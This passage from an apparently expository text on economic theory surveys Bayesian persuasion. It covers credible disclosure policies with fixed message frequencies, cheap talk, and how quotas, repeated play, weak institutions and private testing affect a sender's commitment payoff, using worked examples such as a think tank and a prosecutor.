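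With two states, the graph of v shows whether the sender keeps her full-commitment payoff, provided that her payoff is strictly supermodular and the receiver's is supermodular. The test uses the two posteriors at the ends of the straight part of the concave closure above the prior. If one of them is 0 or 1, only one message leaves the receiver unsure of the state. The outcome is then comonotone, so the sender keeps her full payoff, however many actions there are. The clinic that advised patients on three treatments is an example. If the straight part touches v only at its two ends, and these are strictly between 0 and 1 and lead to different actions, the sender must lose some of that payoff.

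The loss can be partial. Consider again the sender who always wants the highest of the four actions, and who could not gain from a stable outcome when the prior was exactly 0.5. At a prior of 0.51, her best payoffs are:

| | Receiver's posteriors | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No information or cheap talk | 0.51 | 2.110 |
| Credible policy | 0.5 and 1 | 2.128 |
| Full commitment | 0.25 and 0.75 | 2.293 |

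The sender's best credible policy reveals state H in 2 percent of cases and recommends a₄ in those cases. In the remaining cases, this lowers the receiver's belief that the state is H to 0.5, at which he is still willing to take a₃. The sender gains about 0.018, a tenth of what she would gain with full commitment.

### The think tank and the lawmaker

Jain adapts an example from *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* in which cheap talk helps the sender, but less than a credible policy does. A think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or keep the status quo. One reform is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker gets 4 from passing the good reform, 0 from the bad one and 3 from the status quo, so he is willing to pass a reform if he believes it is good with probability at least 3/4. The think tank gets 2 from reform 2,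 1 from reform 1 and 0 from the status quo, whichever reform is good.

Let p be the lawmaker's belief that reform 2 is good. The think tank's payoff v(p) is 1 for p up to 1/4, 0 for p between 1/4 and 3/4, and 2 for p of at least 3/4. If the think tank provides no information, its payoff is 0.

**Full commitment.** The concave closure rises in a straight line from 1 at p = 0 to 2 at p = 3/4. Its height at the prior of 1/2 is

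1 + (1/2)/(3/4) = 5/3.

To get this payoff, the think tank recommends reform 2 whenever it is good and one third of the time when it is bad. Otherwise it recommends reform 1. The lawmaker hears "reform 2" with probability 2/3 and then thinks there is a 3/4 chance that the recommendation is right. He hears "reform 1" with probability 1/3 and is then certain that it is right. If he follows both recommendations, the think tank's expected payoff is (2/3) × 2 + (1/3) × 1 = 5/3.

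**Cheap talk.** Because the think tank does not care which reform is good, every message it uses must be worth the same to it. The policy above does not satisfy this condition, since "reform 2" is worth 2 and "reform 1" is worth only 1. But at a belief of 3/4 the lawmaker is indifferent between reform 2 and the status quo, so he can choose each with probability 1/2 when he hears "reform 2". Both messages are then worth 1, so the think tank gets 1.

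Cheap talk cannot give the sender a payoff above 1. To do so, every message would have to leave the lawmaker with a belief of at least 3/4 in reform 2, which is impossible because the lawmaker's beliefs must average to the prior of 1/2.

More generally, Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid prove in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* that a sender who cares only about the action can get any given payoff s, if s is above her no-information payoff, exactly when some disclosure policy gives her at least s after every message. Full disclosure, for instance, gives the think tank either 1 or 2, so it can get 1. If some messages in such a policy give the sender more than s, she can make them less informative until each gives her exactly s.

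The sender's best cheap-talk payoff is the value at the prior of the *quasiconcave envelope* of v. A function is quasiconcave if its value between any two beliefs is at least the smaller of its values at those beliefs, and the envelope is the smallest quasiconcave function that is never below v. Under the concave closure, the sender can join two points on the graph of v with a sloped line, but cheap talk allows only flat lines. For the think tank, the envelope is 1 when p < 3/4 and 2 when p ≥ 3/4.

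If the frequency of the message "reform 1" is fixed at 1/3, the think tank can follow its full-commitment policy and get 5/3. Reshuffling the messages leaves the frequency of each reform unchanged, so the think tank has no reason to deviate.

Other frequencies are less favourable. If the first message must occur half the time, the sender does best when the lawmaker follows both recommendations, which gives an expected payoff of (1/2) × 1 + (1/2) × 2 = 3/2. Full disclosure achieves this.

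If the first message must occur a quarter of the time, the second occurs three quarters of the time, which is too often to be persuasive. Even if the think tank sends the second message whenever reform 2 is good, the lawmaker's belief after it is only (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, and he keeps the status quo. The think tank then does best to use the rarer message for reform 2, which gives it a payoff of 1/2, less than it would get from cheap talk with unrestricted frequencies. The ordering U_talk ≤ U_cred therefore depends on the sender choosing her own frequencies, as she does in Lin and Liu's model.

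Lipnowski and Ravid also show that when there are finitely many states and actions and the sender cares only about the action, at almost every prior either cheap talk already gives her the best possible outcome or full commitment gives her strictly more than cheap talk. A sender who cares only about the action can credibly obtain her full-commitment payoff, so in the second case fixing her message frequencies is enough to secure that gain.

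### When full commitment adds nothing to cheap talk

Emir Kamenica and Xiao Lin ask the same question about senders in general in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*. A disclosure policy is *deterministic* if the state fully determines the message. Their main result is that, with finitely many states and actions, U_talk = U_full if and only if some deterministic policy is optimal under full commitment. This holds generically, meaning for all pairs of payoff functions outside a set of zero volume.

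First suppose that a deterministic policy is optimal. There are finitely many such policies, so for generic payoffs the receiver has a unique best response to every belief they can produce. Small changes in the policy therefore do not affect his actions. If in some state the sender preferred an action that follows a different message, she could send that message with a small probability in that state. The receiver would respond as before and her payoff would rise, so the policy could not have been optimal. In every state, then, she already gets her favourite among the actions that the policy induces. She would follow the policy without commitment, so it is a cheap-talk equilibrium.

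For the converse, suppose that a cheap-talk equilibrium gives the sender U_full. The proof that a deterministic policy does equally well has two steps:

1. **The receiver does not randomise.** If he randomised between two actions after some message, he would have to be indifferent between them. So would the sender, since otherwise she would do better if he always took the one she preferred. For generic payoffs, she could then split his belief into two nearby beliefs at which he was still indifferent but she was not. If he took her preferred action at each, her payoff would exceed U_full, which is impossible. With two states there is no room for such a split, but generically the two players are not indifferent at the same belief in the first place.
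2. **The sender does not need to randomise.** For generic payoffs, no two actions are worth the same to her in any state. All the messages she sends in a given state must therefore lead to the same action, and she can replace them with one message.

The prosecutor, for example, randomises over which innocent defendants to accuse, and she gains from commitment. Her payoff does not depend on the state, and Kamenica and Lin show that the theorem also holds within this special class of payoffs. Commitment would still help her if she could use only deterministic policies, because she would then disclose everything and get a higher payoff than from cheap talk.

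The size of the gain from randomising is also a poor guide to the value of commitment. If the judge convicted only at a belief of 0.99, the prosecutor's full-commitment payoff would be 0.3/0.99, or about 0.303. Randomising would then add only 0.003 to her payoff, but commitment would add 0.303. In the example with the randomising receiver, the best deterministic policy gives the sender 0.5 and the best policy gives her 1, but commitment adds nothing because cheap talk also gives her 1. That example is one of the exceptions that "generically" excludes. After a small change in payoffs, commitment would typically have a small positive value.

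### How often commitment has no value

To estimate how common such cases are, Kamenica and Lin draw the sender's payoff for each state and action independently from one continuous distribution, and the receiver's from another. With k actions, the probability that commitment has no value is at least

1/k^k.

As the number of states grows, the probability converges to 1/4 for two actions, 1/27 for three and 1/256 for four.

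The bound comes from cases in which the sender asks for her favourite action in each state and the receiver is willing to comply. From each request he learns only that the state is one in which she likes that action best. Since his payoffs are independent of hers, the requested action is his best response with probability 1/k. He must be willing to comply with every request, of which there are at most k, and his willingness to comply with each is independent of the others because they involve different states.

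Other cases are very rare when there are many states. Each action is then very likely to be both players' favourite in some state, so an optimal policy induces every action. A cheap-talk sender who can induce every action will always induce her favourite one for the current state.

These figures describe payoffs drawn at random, but economic payoffs usually have more structure. A sender who wants the highest action in every state can get her favourite outcome only if the receiver would choose that action without any information.

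### What the theorem implies for credible policies

When a deterministic policy is optimal and payoffs are generic, U_talk equals U_full, so U_cred, which lies between them, equals both. A credible sender then keeps the entire full-commitment payoff, but she would get the same payoff from cheap talk, without having her message frequencies fixed.

Conversely, if fixing the frequencies raises her payoff above U_talk, then U_full also exceeds U_talk, and her ideal policy must randomise. Kamenica and Lin apply this to grading, where they call a policy fair if it gives the same grade to students who are identical in every respect that matters to the school or to employers. If a school benefits from committing to a fixed grade distribution or a cap on the average grade, its ideal policy is unfair.

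The school might still be unable to carry out its ideal policy credibly, in which case it must settle for its best stable outcome. For generic receiver payoffs, a sender's best stable outcome must randomise if her payoff is strictly supermodular and her best stable payoff exceeds U_talk. Suppose instead that a deterministic policy produced the best stable outcome. Since this outcome does not give her a cheap-talk equilibrium, there is a state in which she would prefer another action that the policy induces, say a higher one. Let a be the best such action, or the lowest of them if there are several, and let s be the highest state that gets an action below a. By supermodularity, she wants the switch to a at least as much in s. She can switch s to a with a small probability, and the outcome remains comonotone because all higher states already get a or a higher action. The receiver strictly preferred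 to obey, so he still does. The new outcome is therefore stable and pays her more, which is a contradiction.

The theorem can fail when the receiver has a continuum of actions. Suppose the earlier sender still wants the receiver's action to exceed the state by b = 10, but the receiver can now choose any number, so his action equals the expected state. Her expected loss is b² plus the average variance remaining in his beliefs, so full disclosure, a deterministic policy, is her unique best choice. As before, cheap talk conveys nothing. The proof fails because the receiver responds to even the smallest blurring of a message. A credible sender still keeps her full-commitment payoff, because full disclosure remains stable.

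## What could hold the sender to her message frequencies?

The results so far assume that the sender cannot change how often she sends each message. Something has to enforce that limit, even though nobody can check which message she sent in which state.

### What outsiders can count

A single message reveals nothing about frequencies, so Lin and Liu interpret their model as describing a very large population, such as one year's students or the thousands of bonds an agency rates.

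Anyone can count published grades or ratings, but to check the grading rule, an employer would also need to know each student's ability, which is what he hoped to learn from the grade. A rating agency may be tempted to give issuers better ratings in exchange for future business, but investors would notice if the share of top ratings rose.

The format of some kinds of message fixes their frequencies. Lin and Liu mention a 2007 model by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which the sender ranks several issues. She can put the wrong issue first, but each ranking has only one first place.

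When messages are grades or ratings, publishing their distribution stops the sender from changing it only if the receiver's reaction to an unexpected distribution would deter her.

### If the receiver sees the distribution before he acts

Lin and Liu study this reaction in a game with three steps:

1. The sender chooses any disclosure policy, with any message frequencies.
2. Chance draws a state and a message according to that policy.
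3. The receiver sees the message and the overall frequency of every message, but not the policy itself, and takes an action.

The receiver can deter the sender from changing the frequencies by treating any unexpected distribution as uninformative. This belief is always possible, because the sender could have produced the same frequencies by sending messages at random. Suppose the employer expects the school to pass 60 percent of its students and sees that it passed 70 percent. If he concludes that the school chose who passed at random, he thinks a passing student has high ability with probability 0.3, and he hires nobody. The school's payoff falls from 0.9 to 0.

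Proposition 6 covers the subgame perfect equilibria of this game in which nobody randomises over strategies. (Subgame perfection requires the receiver to respond optimally when the sender visibly discloses nothing.) A policy and a response to it form an equilibrium outcome if and only if

- the policy is credible and the receiver responds optimally to it;
- the sender gets at least her lowest no-information payoff, meaning the one she gets if the receiver breaks any tie at the prior against her.

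The first condition is necessary because the receiver cannot react to a reshuffle that leaves the frequencies unchanged. The second is necessary because the sender can always send the same message in every state. The receiver then sees one message with a frequency of 100 percent, knows it is uninformative, and acts on the prior. Together the two conditions are sufficient, since the receiver can respond to any other message distribution with whichever of his best responses to the prior the sender likes least.

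The second condition excludes some stable outcomes. Full disclosure is stable for the clinic that advised patients on three treatments, but it gives the clinic a payoff of −0.3. In this game the clinic would instead give every patient the same advice and get 0.

The proposition shows that the receiver's beliefs can hold the sender to her message frequencies, but not that they will. There is also an equilibrium in which the employer treats every grade distribution as uninformative and hires nobody. It may also seem harsh for the employer to ignore all of a school's grades because the school passed 59 percent of its students instead of 60.

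In the school's case, a gentler reaction from the employer would also work. Suppose that, whatever fraction f of students pass, he assumes the school passed its strongest students first, as it would want to if he hired those who passed. He then hires those who pass if 0.3/f is at least 0.5, which means f is at most 0.6. The school's payoff is 0.6 + (f − 0.3) for f between 0.3 and 0.6, and zero above 0.6, so the school would choose a 60 percent pass rate voluntarily.

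### Classes of ordinary size

In a real class, the share of strong students varies from year to year. Lin and Liu's finite model has N cases, each drawn independently from the prior. The sender sees them all and must use each message a fixed number of times, regardless of the draw. The receiver knows these quotas but not the actual mix of cases.

Suppose a class has ten students and the school must pass six. It passes the strong students first. On average three students are strong, but in a rare year more than six are, and then some strong students fail. The average share of strong students among the passes is therefore about 49.8 percent, just below one half, so the employer hires nobody. If the school must pass five, the share is about 58.8 percent, the employer hires those who pass, and the school's payoff is about 0.79 per student. In a class of 100 with 59 passes, the payoff per student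 is about 0.89, close to the 0.90 of the large-population model.

Lin and Liu's Proposition 5 relates the two models in general:

- If stable profiles of the finite model come arbitrarily close to some policy and response in the large-population model, then that policy is credible and that response is optimal.
- Conversely, stable profiles of the finite model come arbitrarily close to any policy and response that are *strictly* stable. This means that every other policy with the same frequencies pays the sender less, and every other response pays the receiver less.

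The school's best policy is not strictly stable, because the employer is indifferent about hiring. But if the school passes slightly fewer weak students, both sides have strict preferences, so the proposition covers policies that give the school almost 0.90. The proposition doesn't cover the prosecutor, who is indifferent among all reshuffles. Her outcome can still be approximated in large finite samples because she is willing to accuse the guilty first, so strictness is sufficient for the approximation but not necessary.

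The finite model still assumes that the sender obeys her quotas. In a long relationship, the receiver may be able to enforce them himself.

### Quotas in repeated decisions

Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 how to constrain people's reports by linking many similar decisions. Across those decisions, each person must report each type as often as the prior predicts. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2012), in *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games*, used a similar quota in repeated cheap talk.

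In their example, the state is L or R with equal probability, independently in each period, and the receiver chooses l or r. The sender gets 2 from r in either state. From l she gets 1 in state R and c in state L, where c is between 1 and 2. The receiver gets 3/2 on average if his action always matches the state. Without information, his best choice is r, which gives him 1 on average. If they met only once, the sender would ask for r in both states and the receiver would ignore her.

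Let c = 1.5, and suppose that the sender and receiver meet repeatedly. In odd periods, the sender announces the state and the receiver follows her. In even periods, he switches to the action he did not play in the period before, so if he plays r today, he plays l tomorrow. If the state is L and she announces R, she gains 0.5 today but loses 0.75 on average tomorrow, so she is honest if a payoff tomorrow is worth more than two thirds of the same payoff today. If the state is R and she announces L, she loses 1 today and gains only 0.75 tomorrow.

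The receiver wastes half the periods under this scheme. He does better with long blocks of 2N periods, in which he follows the sender until she has announced one of the states N times, then plays the other action until the block ends. Under this rule, a patient sender reports truthfully in most periods, and the average payoffs approach 1.75 for her and 3/2 for the receiver. She would get 2 if he ignored her, so a quota can also leave the sender worse off.

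When the quota for one announcement runs out, the receiver may have to play l although r would give him a higher payoff. Renault and colleagues assume that the sender sees the receiver's actions. If he refuses to play l, she permanently stops giving him information, and his average payoff falls to 1. Because of this threat, their main theorem does not require obedience after each message. If the players are very patient and some technical conditions hold, it is enough that the receiver's average payoff is no lower than without information, and that truthful reporting is the sender's best choice among all ways of reporting that reproduce the true state frequencies.

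Such threats may not work if the players can renegotiate. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study an adviser and a decision-maker who face a new, independent problem in each period. Some equilibrium gives the decision-maker his best possible payoff, but no payoffs close to it are immune to renegotiation.

### Enforcing quotas without feedback

The sender often cannot see what the receiver does. A financial adviser, for example, may not know whether a client followed her recommendations. Jain studies repeated cheap talk in which the sender sees neither the receiver's actions nor her own payoffs. The sender's threat to stop giving information is then useless, because she would not know when to carry it out.

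Take a credible policy that sends each message m with probability P(m), together with the receiver's best response to it. Jain's players use them as follows:

1. They divide time into blocks of N periods, and message m gets a quota of N × P(m) periods in each block.
2. The sender follows the policy in every period.
3. The receiver responds to each message as he would in the one-period problem, as long as its quota is not full.
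4. If its quota is full, he ignores the message and acts as if he had received a different one whose quota still has room.
5. At the start of the next block, all the counts return to zero.

The receiver therefore uses each message exactly N × P(m) times per block, whatever the sender does. Suppose a school sends an employer one student at a time, in blocks of 100 with a quota of 60 passes. If the school passed every student, the employer would hire the first 60 and treat the other 40 as fails. The 60 hires would be a random selection, so the school's average payoff would be 0.6 × (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.78, less than the 0.90 it gets in the one-period problem.

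The same reasoning applies to every deviation. The frequencies of the states in the periods when the receiver uses each message, averaged over all the messages, must match the prior. Any deviation in the long game therefore has the same average effect as some reshuffle in the one-period problem, and because the policy is credible, no reshuffle benefits the sender. The order of messages within a block hardly matters to a patient sender.

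Quotas rarely affect an honest sender's messages. If the school follows its policy, the number of passes in a block of 100 differs from 60 by about 4 on average, so the employer overrides about 4 percent of the grades. In a block of 10,000, he overrides about 39 grades, or 0.4 percent.

The receiver needs no threat to make him follow the messages. The sender does not see his actions and so cannot react to them, which makes it optimal for the receiver to choose the best action for the current period. Because the policy and response come from a stable outcome, that action is to follow the message, unless the message's quota is full.

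Overriding a message may lower the receiver's payoff, so these strategies are only approximately optimal. Jain uses *uniform equilibrium*, which allows for such small losses. A pair of payoffs is a uniform equilibrium payoff if, for every ε > 0, there are strategies that, for all sufficiently patient players, yield payoffs within ε of that pair and leave no player able to gain more than ε by deviating.

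Jain states in Theorem 1 that every pair of payoffs the players can get in the one-period problem with fixed message frequencies is a uniform equilibrium payoff, and so is every weighted average of such pairs. The receiver may randomise. The sender cannot get more than her full-commitment payoff, and she gets exactly that if her payoff depends only on the action.

The theorem allows the state to persist from one period to the next, as long as the chance of moving to a new state depends only on the new state. Independent states satisfy this condition, and so does a state that stays fixed until an occasional shock redraws it.

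When the state persists, the sender has to account for how today's message also changes the receiver's beliefs tomorrow. Suppose an agency rates a firm every quarter, and the firm is sound in 30 percent of quarters over the long run. Each quarter the firm keeps its condition with probability 1/2. Otherwise its condition is drawn afresh, with a 30 percent chance of being sound. The agency wants investors to believe the firm is sound with probability 0.5 after a good rating and 0 after a bad one.

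After a good rating, investors start the next quarter with a belief of 0.4, halfway between 0.5 and 0.3. The agency can move their belief back to 0.5 or 0 by giving a good rating with probability 0.8. After a bad rating, they start at 0.15, and that probability is 0.3. In the long run, 60 percent of quarters follow a good rating and 40 percent follow a bad one, so the frequency of good ratings is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as in the one-period problem.

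### Independent states

If the states are independent across periods, Theorem 1 gives the whole set of uniform equilibrium payoffs. Jain's Proposition 2 states that these are exactly the one-period payoffs with fixed message frequencies and their weighted averages.

More elaborate tests, such as counting how often one message follows another, would not help the receiver detect an exchange of some of the states behind two messages. In any period, the sender can make such an exchange while keeping the probability of each message the same, given everything sent before. When states are independent, the sequence of messages then has the same distribution as it would without the exchange, so no test can detect it. If such exchanges were profitable in more than a negligible share of periods, she would make them.

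If the quality of each car is independent of the last, the car seller's average payoff is therefore still 0.3, however long she deals with the same buyer.

### When past states help to check messages

If states persist, one message contains information about the next state, and the receiver can use this to detect more deviations. Jain gives an example with two states, each of which continues into the next period with probability 2/3. In each cell below, the sender's payoff comes first:

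| | a₁ | a₂ | a₀ | a₃ | a₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1, 4 | 4, 2 | 0, 1/2 | 3, −2 | 0, −8 |
| State 2 | 2, −8 | −1, −2 | 0, 1/2 | 3, 2 | 0, 4 |
| Best for the receiver if his belief in state 2 is | 0 to 1/4 | 1/4 to 3/8 | 3/8 to 5/8 | 5/8 to 3/4 | 3/4 to 1 |

In every odd period, the sender reveals the state with the message "low" for state 1 or "high" for state 2. In the following even period she repeats the message. By then the state may have changed, so the receiver assigns state 2 probability 1/3 after "low" and 2/3 after "high". He takes a₁ or a₄ in odd periods and a₂ or a₃ in even ones. If she ever fails to repeat a message, he ignores her and takes a₀ forever.

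The sender gets an average of 1/2 in odd periods and 8/3 in even ones, or 19/12 overall. The receiver gets 4 in odd periods and 2/3 in even ones, or 7/3 overall.

In odd periods, swapping the two messages would raise the sender's payoff from 1/2 to 1. But she would have to repeat the wrong message in the next period, where her payoff would fall from 8/3 to 11/6. Her overall average would fall from 19/12 to 17/12. Sending the same message in both states would give her an average of 3/2, which is also less than 19/12.

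A receiver who checked only the overall frequencies could not prevent the swap. The sender could swap the messages in odd periods and send the correct ones in even periods. Each message would still occur half the time, and she would get 11/6. The receiver catches her by checking pairs of messages.

Fixed message frequencies alone cannot support these payoffs. If some message in the one-period problem left p, the receiver's belief in state 2, below 1/4, he would take a₁, which gives the sender a payoff 1 higher in state 2 than in state 1. Since p averages to 1/2, some other message would have to leave it above 1/2, and the actions he might then take give her the same payoff in both states. She could gain by sending the first message in some state 2 cases where she would have sent the second, and the second in equally many state 1 cases where she would have sent the first. This would leave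 the message frequencies unchanged. So in any one-period equilibrium, p is at least 1/4 after every message. At such beliefs the receiver's expected payoff is at most 4p, so on average he gets at most 2, which is less than 7/3.

In Jain's example, only the receiver does better than he could with fixed frequencies. In the one-period problem, the sender could recommend a₂ always in state 1 and a third of the time in state 2, and a₄ otherwise. This outcome is stable and gives her a payoff of 11/6, more than the 19/12 she gets in the example. The example shows that richer tests can support new payoffs, but not that they raise the sender's best payoff.

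Even when states persist, the sender can deviate without any test detecting it by inventing a sequence of states with the same statistical pattern as the real one and sending the messages that would have gone with it. Jain proves that the outcome behind any uniform equilibrium payoff must be obedient and leave the sender nothing to gain from deviating this way.

### Will the receiver enforce the quota?

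Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), in *Goodwill in communication*, also study repeated advice without feedback and reach the opposite conclusion. They find that an ongoing relationship often helps the adviser but can never restore commitment. They show that her problem is equivalent to cheap talk in which she can also burn money, up to a cap. She burns money by accepting a worse future in the relationship after some messages.

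They use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires the receiver to act optimally, given his beliefs, after every history. His actions do not affect what happens later, so he must always take the best action for the current period. Jain's receiver does not do this when a quota is full.

This difference matters a great deal for the think tank that prefers reform 2 to reform 1. Suppose it advises the lawmaker on a new and independent pair of reforms in every period. If he always acts on his current belief, then in every period the think tank sends some message that gives it a payoff of at most 1, as in one-off cheap talk. Let V be the highest average payoff it can get in any perfect Bayesian equilibrium. After it sends such a message, its average payoff from the next period on is at most V. It must be willing to send that message, so V is no higher than a weighted average of 1 and V, which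 means V cannot exceed 1.

With quotas, the think tank can get 5/3, because the lawmaker sometimes acts against his beliefs. If the think tank uses up its quota of "reform 1" early, he passes reform 2 for the rest of the block, whatever it recommends. This makes up for the lower payoff from each "reform 1". In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium he could not reward the think tank this way, because he would not pass reform 2 after learning that reform 1 was the good one.

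Enforcing the quotas lowers the lawmaker's payoff only slightly. In a block of 900 periods, he overrides about 11 recommendations on average, which lowers his payoff by about 0.04 per period. With 90,000 periods, the loss is about 0.004 per period. The loss approaches zero as blocks get longer but never reaches it, so the strategies can be a uniform equilibrium without being a perfect Bayesian one.

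Kuvalekar and colleagues' result therefore applies to a receiver who always does what is best for him at the moment, and Jain's to one who will stick to a counting rule even when breaking it would serve him slightly better. An employer with a fixed annual hiring plan may be closer to Jain's receiver. The problem arises only because the receiver must act on some messages before he has seen the rest. An employer who sees the whole year's grade distribution before he hires anyone, as in Lin and Liu's game, never has to act against a grade he believes.

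## What happens when commitment fails in some other way?

A sender who cares only about the receiver's action gets her full-commitment payoff if her message frequencies are fixed. But her commitment can fail in other ways. She might replace an unwelcome report, hide some of her evidence or misreport the state to whoever publishes her information. All the senders below have such state-independent payoffs, so any loss comes from these other failures.

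### A report that the sender may replace

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender who announces a disclosure policy but may be able to interfere with it. With probability χ, the message comes from the announced policy. Otherwise, the sender learns the state and sends whatever message she likes. The receiver sees the message but does not know whether the policy or the sender chose it.

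If the message "guilty" leads to conviction, a prosecutor who can interfere always sends it. To keep the judge willing to convict at χ = 0.8, she must design an official investigation that reports "guilty" for only 2/7 of innocent defendants instead of 3/7. Counting interference, the judge still sees "guilty" for 0.2 + 0.8 × 2/7 = 3/7 of innocent defendants and still convicts in 60 percent of cases.

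At χ = 4/7, interference alone leads to the accusation of 3/7 of the innocent, so the judge convicts only if the official investigation is always accurate. If χ is any lower, most of the accused are innocent even when the official investigation is perfect, and the judge never convicts. The prosecutor's payoff therefore drops from 0.6 to 0 as χ falls below 4/7. With fixed frequencies, she could not have made these extra accusations.

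With more than two actions, the loss can come in stages. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a country's leader wants a firm to invest, and the central bank reports on whether the economy is good or bad, which are equally likely. The firm invests 2 if it believes the economy is good with probability at least 3/4, 0 if that probability is below 1/4, and 1 in between. The leader's payoff is the amount invested.

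| Probability χ that the report is independent | Leader's best payoff | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 or more | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Below 2/3 | 1 | 0.25 |

With full commitment, the leader moves the firm's belief to 1/4 or 3/4, and the firm earns no more than it would without a report. At χ = 2/3, she can get the large investment only if the official report reveals everything. The firm then sometimes avoids investing when the economy is bad, so it benefits from the bank's weakness. Below 2/3, even a fully revealing report is too unreliable to get the large investment, and the leader gets only her no-information payoff.

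Lipnowski and colleagues find the sender's best payoff in general by dividing the messages into two groups. The first contains the messages she chooses when she can interfere, which must all give her the same payoff, as in cheap talk. The second contains messages that are sent only under the announced policy. None of these can give her a higher payoff than the messages in the first group, or she would choose it when she could interfere.

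Let γ be the receiver's average belief after messages in the first group, β his average belief after messages in the second, and k the probability of the second group. Let v̄ be the quasiconcave envelope of v, which gives the best cheap-talk payoff at each belief. The messages in the first group pay at most v̄(γ). For the second group, we cap v at v̄(γ) and take the concave closure of the capped function, which we can call W_γ. The sender's best payoff is the solution to

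maximise k W_γ(β) + (1 − k) v̄(γ)

subject to kβ + (1 − k)γ = μ₀ and (1 − k)γ(θ) ≥ (1 − χ)μ₀(θ) for every state θ.

The first constraint requires beliefs to average to the prior. The second holds because every case in which she interferes falls in the first group. For the leader at χ = 0.7, the solution is γ = 3/4, β = 1/8 and k = 0.4. The cap of 2 does not bind, W_γ(1/8) is 0.5, and her payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.4.

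Sudden drops like the prosecutor's are common. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that if commitment benefits the sender at some prior, there is a prior and a value of χ at which an arbitrarily small fall in χ causes a discrete loss. But the drop rarely occurs right at χ = 1, so a very small chance of interference usually reduces the sender's payoff only slightly.

The exceptions are senders who can get their favourite action only by ruling out some state. One is the job candidate whom the recruiter would give a long-term contract only if he were certain she was qualified. If there is any chance she can replace her references, no reference can make him certain, because she would also use that reference if she were unqualified. Her payoff then falls from 0.5 to at most 0.067.

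### Private tests and selective disclosure

A sender who cannot forge or replace results may still be able to collect more than she shows. In the model of Dai and colleagues, she publicly commits to an initial experiment and discloses its result. She can then privately run up to t more experiments and disclose any of their results. She knows t, but the receiver does not.

Suppose the state is good or bad, the receiver can take action 0, 2 or 3, and the sender's payoff equals the action. The receiver takes action 0 if his belief in the good state is below 1/3, action 3 if it is at least 2/3, and action 2 in between. At a prior of 0.2, the sender's best full-commitment policy moves his belief to either 0 or 1/3. It moves to 1/3 with probability 0.6, so her expected payoff is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

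Now let t be 0 or 1 with equal probability. To get 1.2, the sender must leave the receiver with a belief of exactly 1/3 whenever the state is good, whether or not she has another test. So after some initial result, he takes action 2 if she discloses nothing more. If she has another test, she can use it to learn the state and disclose the result only if the state is good. She then gets 3 in the good state and still gets 2 in the bad state. This deviation is profitable, so no equilibrium gives her 1.2.

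The receiver's uncertainty about t is essential. If he knew that the sender could run exactly five further tests, she could prove she was hiding nothing by running five uninformative ones and disclosing all the results. Dai and colleagues show that when t is known, the sender gets her full-commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

When t is unknown, the outcome depends on whether the sender's best full-commitment policy creates a *tempting* belief. A belief is tempting if she would gain by proving one of the states that the receiver still thinks possible. (Dai and colleagues call such beliefs "non-credible", which is unrelated to Lin and Liu's use of "credible" for policies.) In the example, 1/3 is tempting because proving the good state would raise her payoff from 2 to 3.

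Their Theorem 1 assumes that the receiver's payoff is strictly supermodular, that the sender always wants a higher action, and that her best full-commitment policy is unique. If this policy creates no tempting belief, some equilibrium gives her the full-commitment payoff, whatever the distribution of t. If it does create one, then for some distributions of t, her payoff in every equilibrium falls short of the full-commitment payoff by at least a fixed amount.

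The proof of the second part compares senders with different numbers of tests. A sender with t + 1 tests can copy a sender with t tests, then use her last test to exploit any tempting belief. If the sender's average payoff were close to the full-commitment level, tempting beliefs would have to occur often, so each additional test would typically raise her payoff. If enough values of t had similar probability, these gains would add up to more than the difference between her highest and lowest possible payoffs, which is impossible.

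A tempting belief does no harm in some cases where t has only a few possible values. Suppose the receiver's actions are 0, 2, 3 and 3.5, and he moves up to the next action when his belief in the good state reaches 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The prior is 3/8. With probability 2/3 the sender can run one private test, and otherwise she can run none. In an equilibrium that Dai and colleagues construct, a sender who can test chooses a test that is always positive in the good state and is positive 3/5 of the time in the bad state. She discloses only positive results. The receiver's belief is then 1/2 after a positive result and 1/4 after silence, the same beliefs that full commitment would create. Using her test to prove the good state instead would give her about 2.56 on average, compared with 2.75 from the imperfect test.

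The prosecutor's best policy leaves the judge with a belief of 0 or 0.5. Neither belief is tempting, because the judge already convicts at 0.5. The prosecutor can therefore keep her payoff of 0.6 in some equilibrium even though she can hide results. However, if t has no upper limit, she gets only her full-disclosure payoff of 0.3 in another equilibrium, where the judge assumes that she is hiding proof of innocence unless she proves guilt.

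### When even the first test is private

Arieli and Stewart drop the public initial experiment. The receiver sees only the results the sender chooses to disclose and the design of the tests that produced them. If the sender can always run at least one test and cares only about the receiver's action, they find an equilibrium that gives her the full-commitment payoff. In this equilibrium, she repeats the same test as often as she can and discloses the result that leads to her favourite action.

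Suppose the prosecutor is equally likely to be able to run one test or two. A second test gives her another chance to get a false "guilty" result, so each test must be stricter than in the original example. If each test returns "guilty" for an innocent defendant with probability 0.32 instead of 3/7, she can show a "guilty" result for 32 percent of innocent defendants with one test and about 54 percent with two. The average is 3/7, so after a "guilty" result the judge again believes the defendant is guilty with probability 0.5.

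This result also applies to the sender who wants actions 0, 2 and 3. It differs from Dai and colleagues' result because it makes different assumptions about how the receiver may respond to evidence he did not expect. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem uses weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which puts no restrictions on the receiver's beliefs after such evidence. If the sender unexpectedly proved that the state was good, the receiver could conclude that it was bad and take action 0. This is hard to defend when evidence cannot be forged. Arieli and Stewart also consider a version in which the receiver must accept proof. In that version, they can guarantee the full-commitment payoff only under a further condition, which for state-independent payoffs amounts to having no tempting beliefs.

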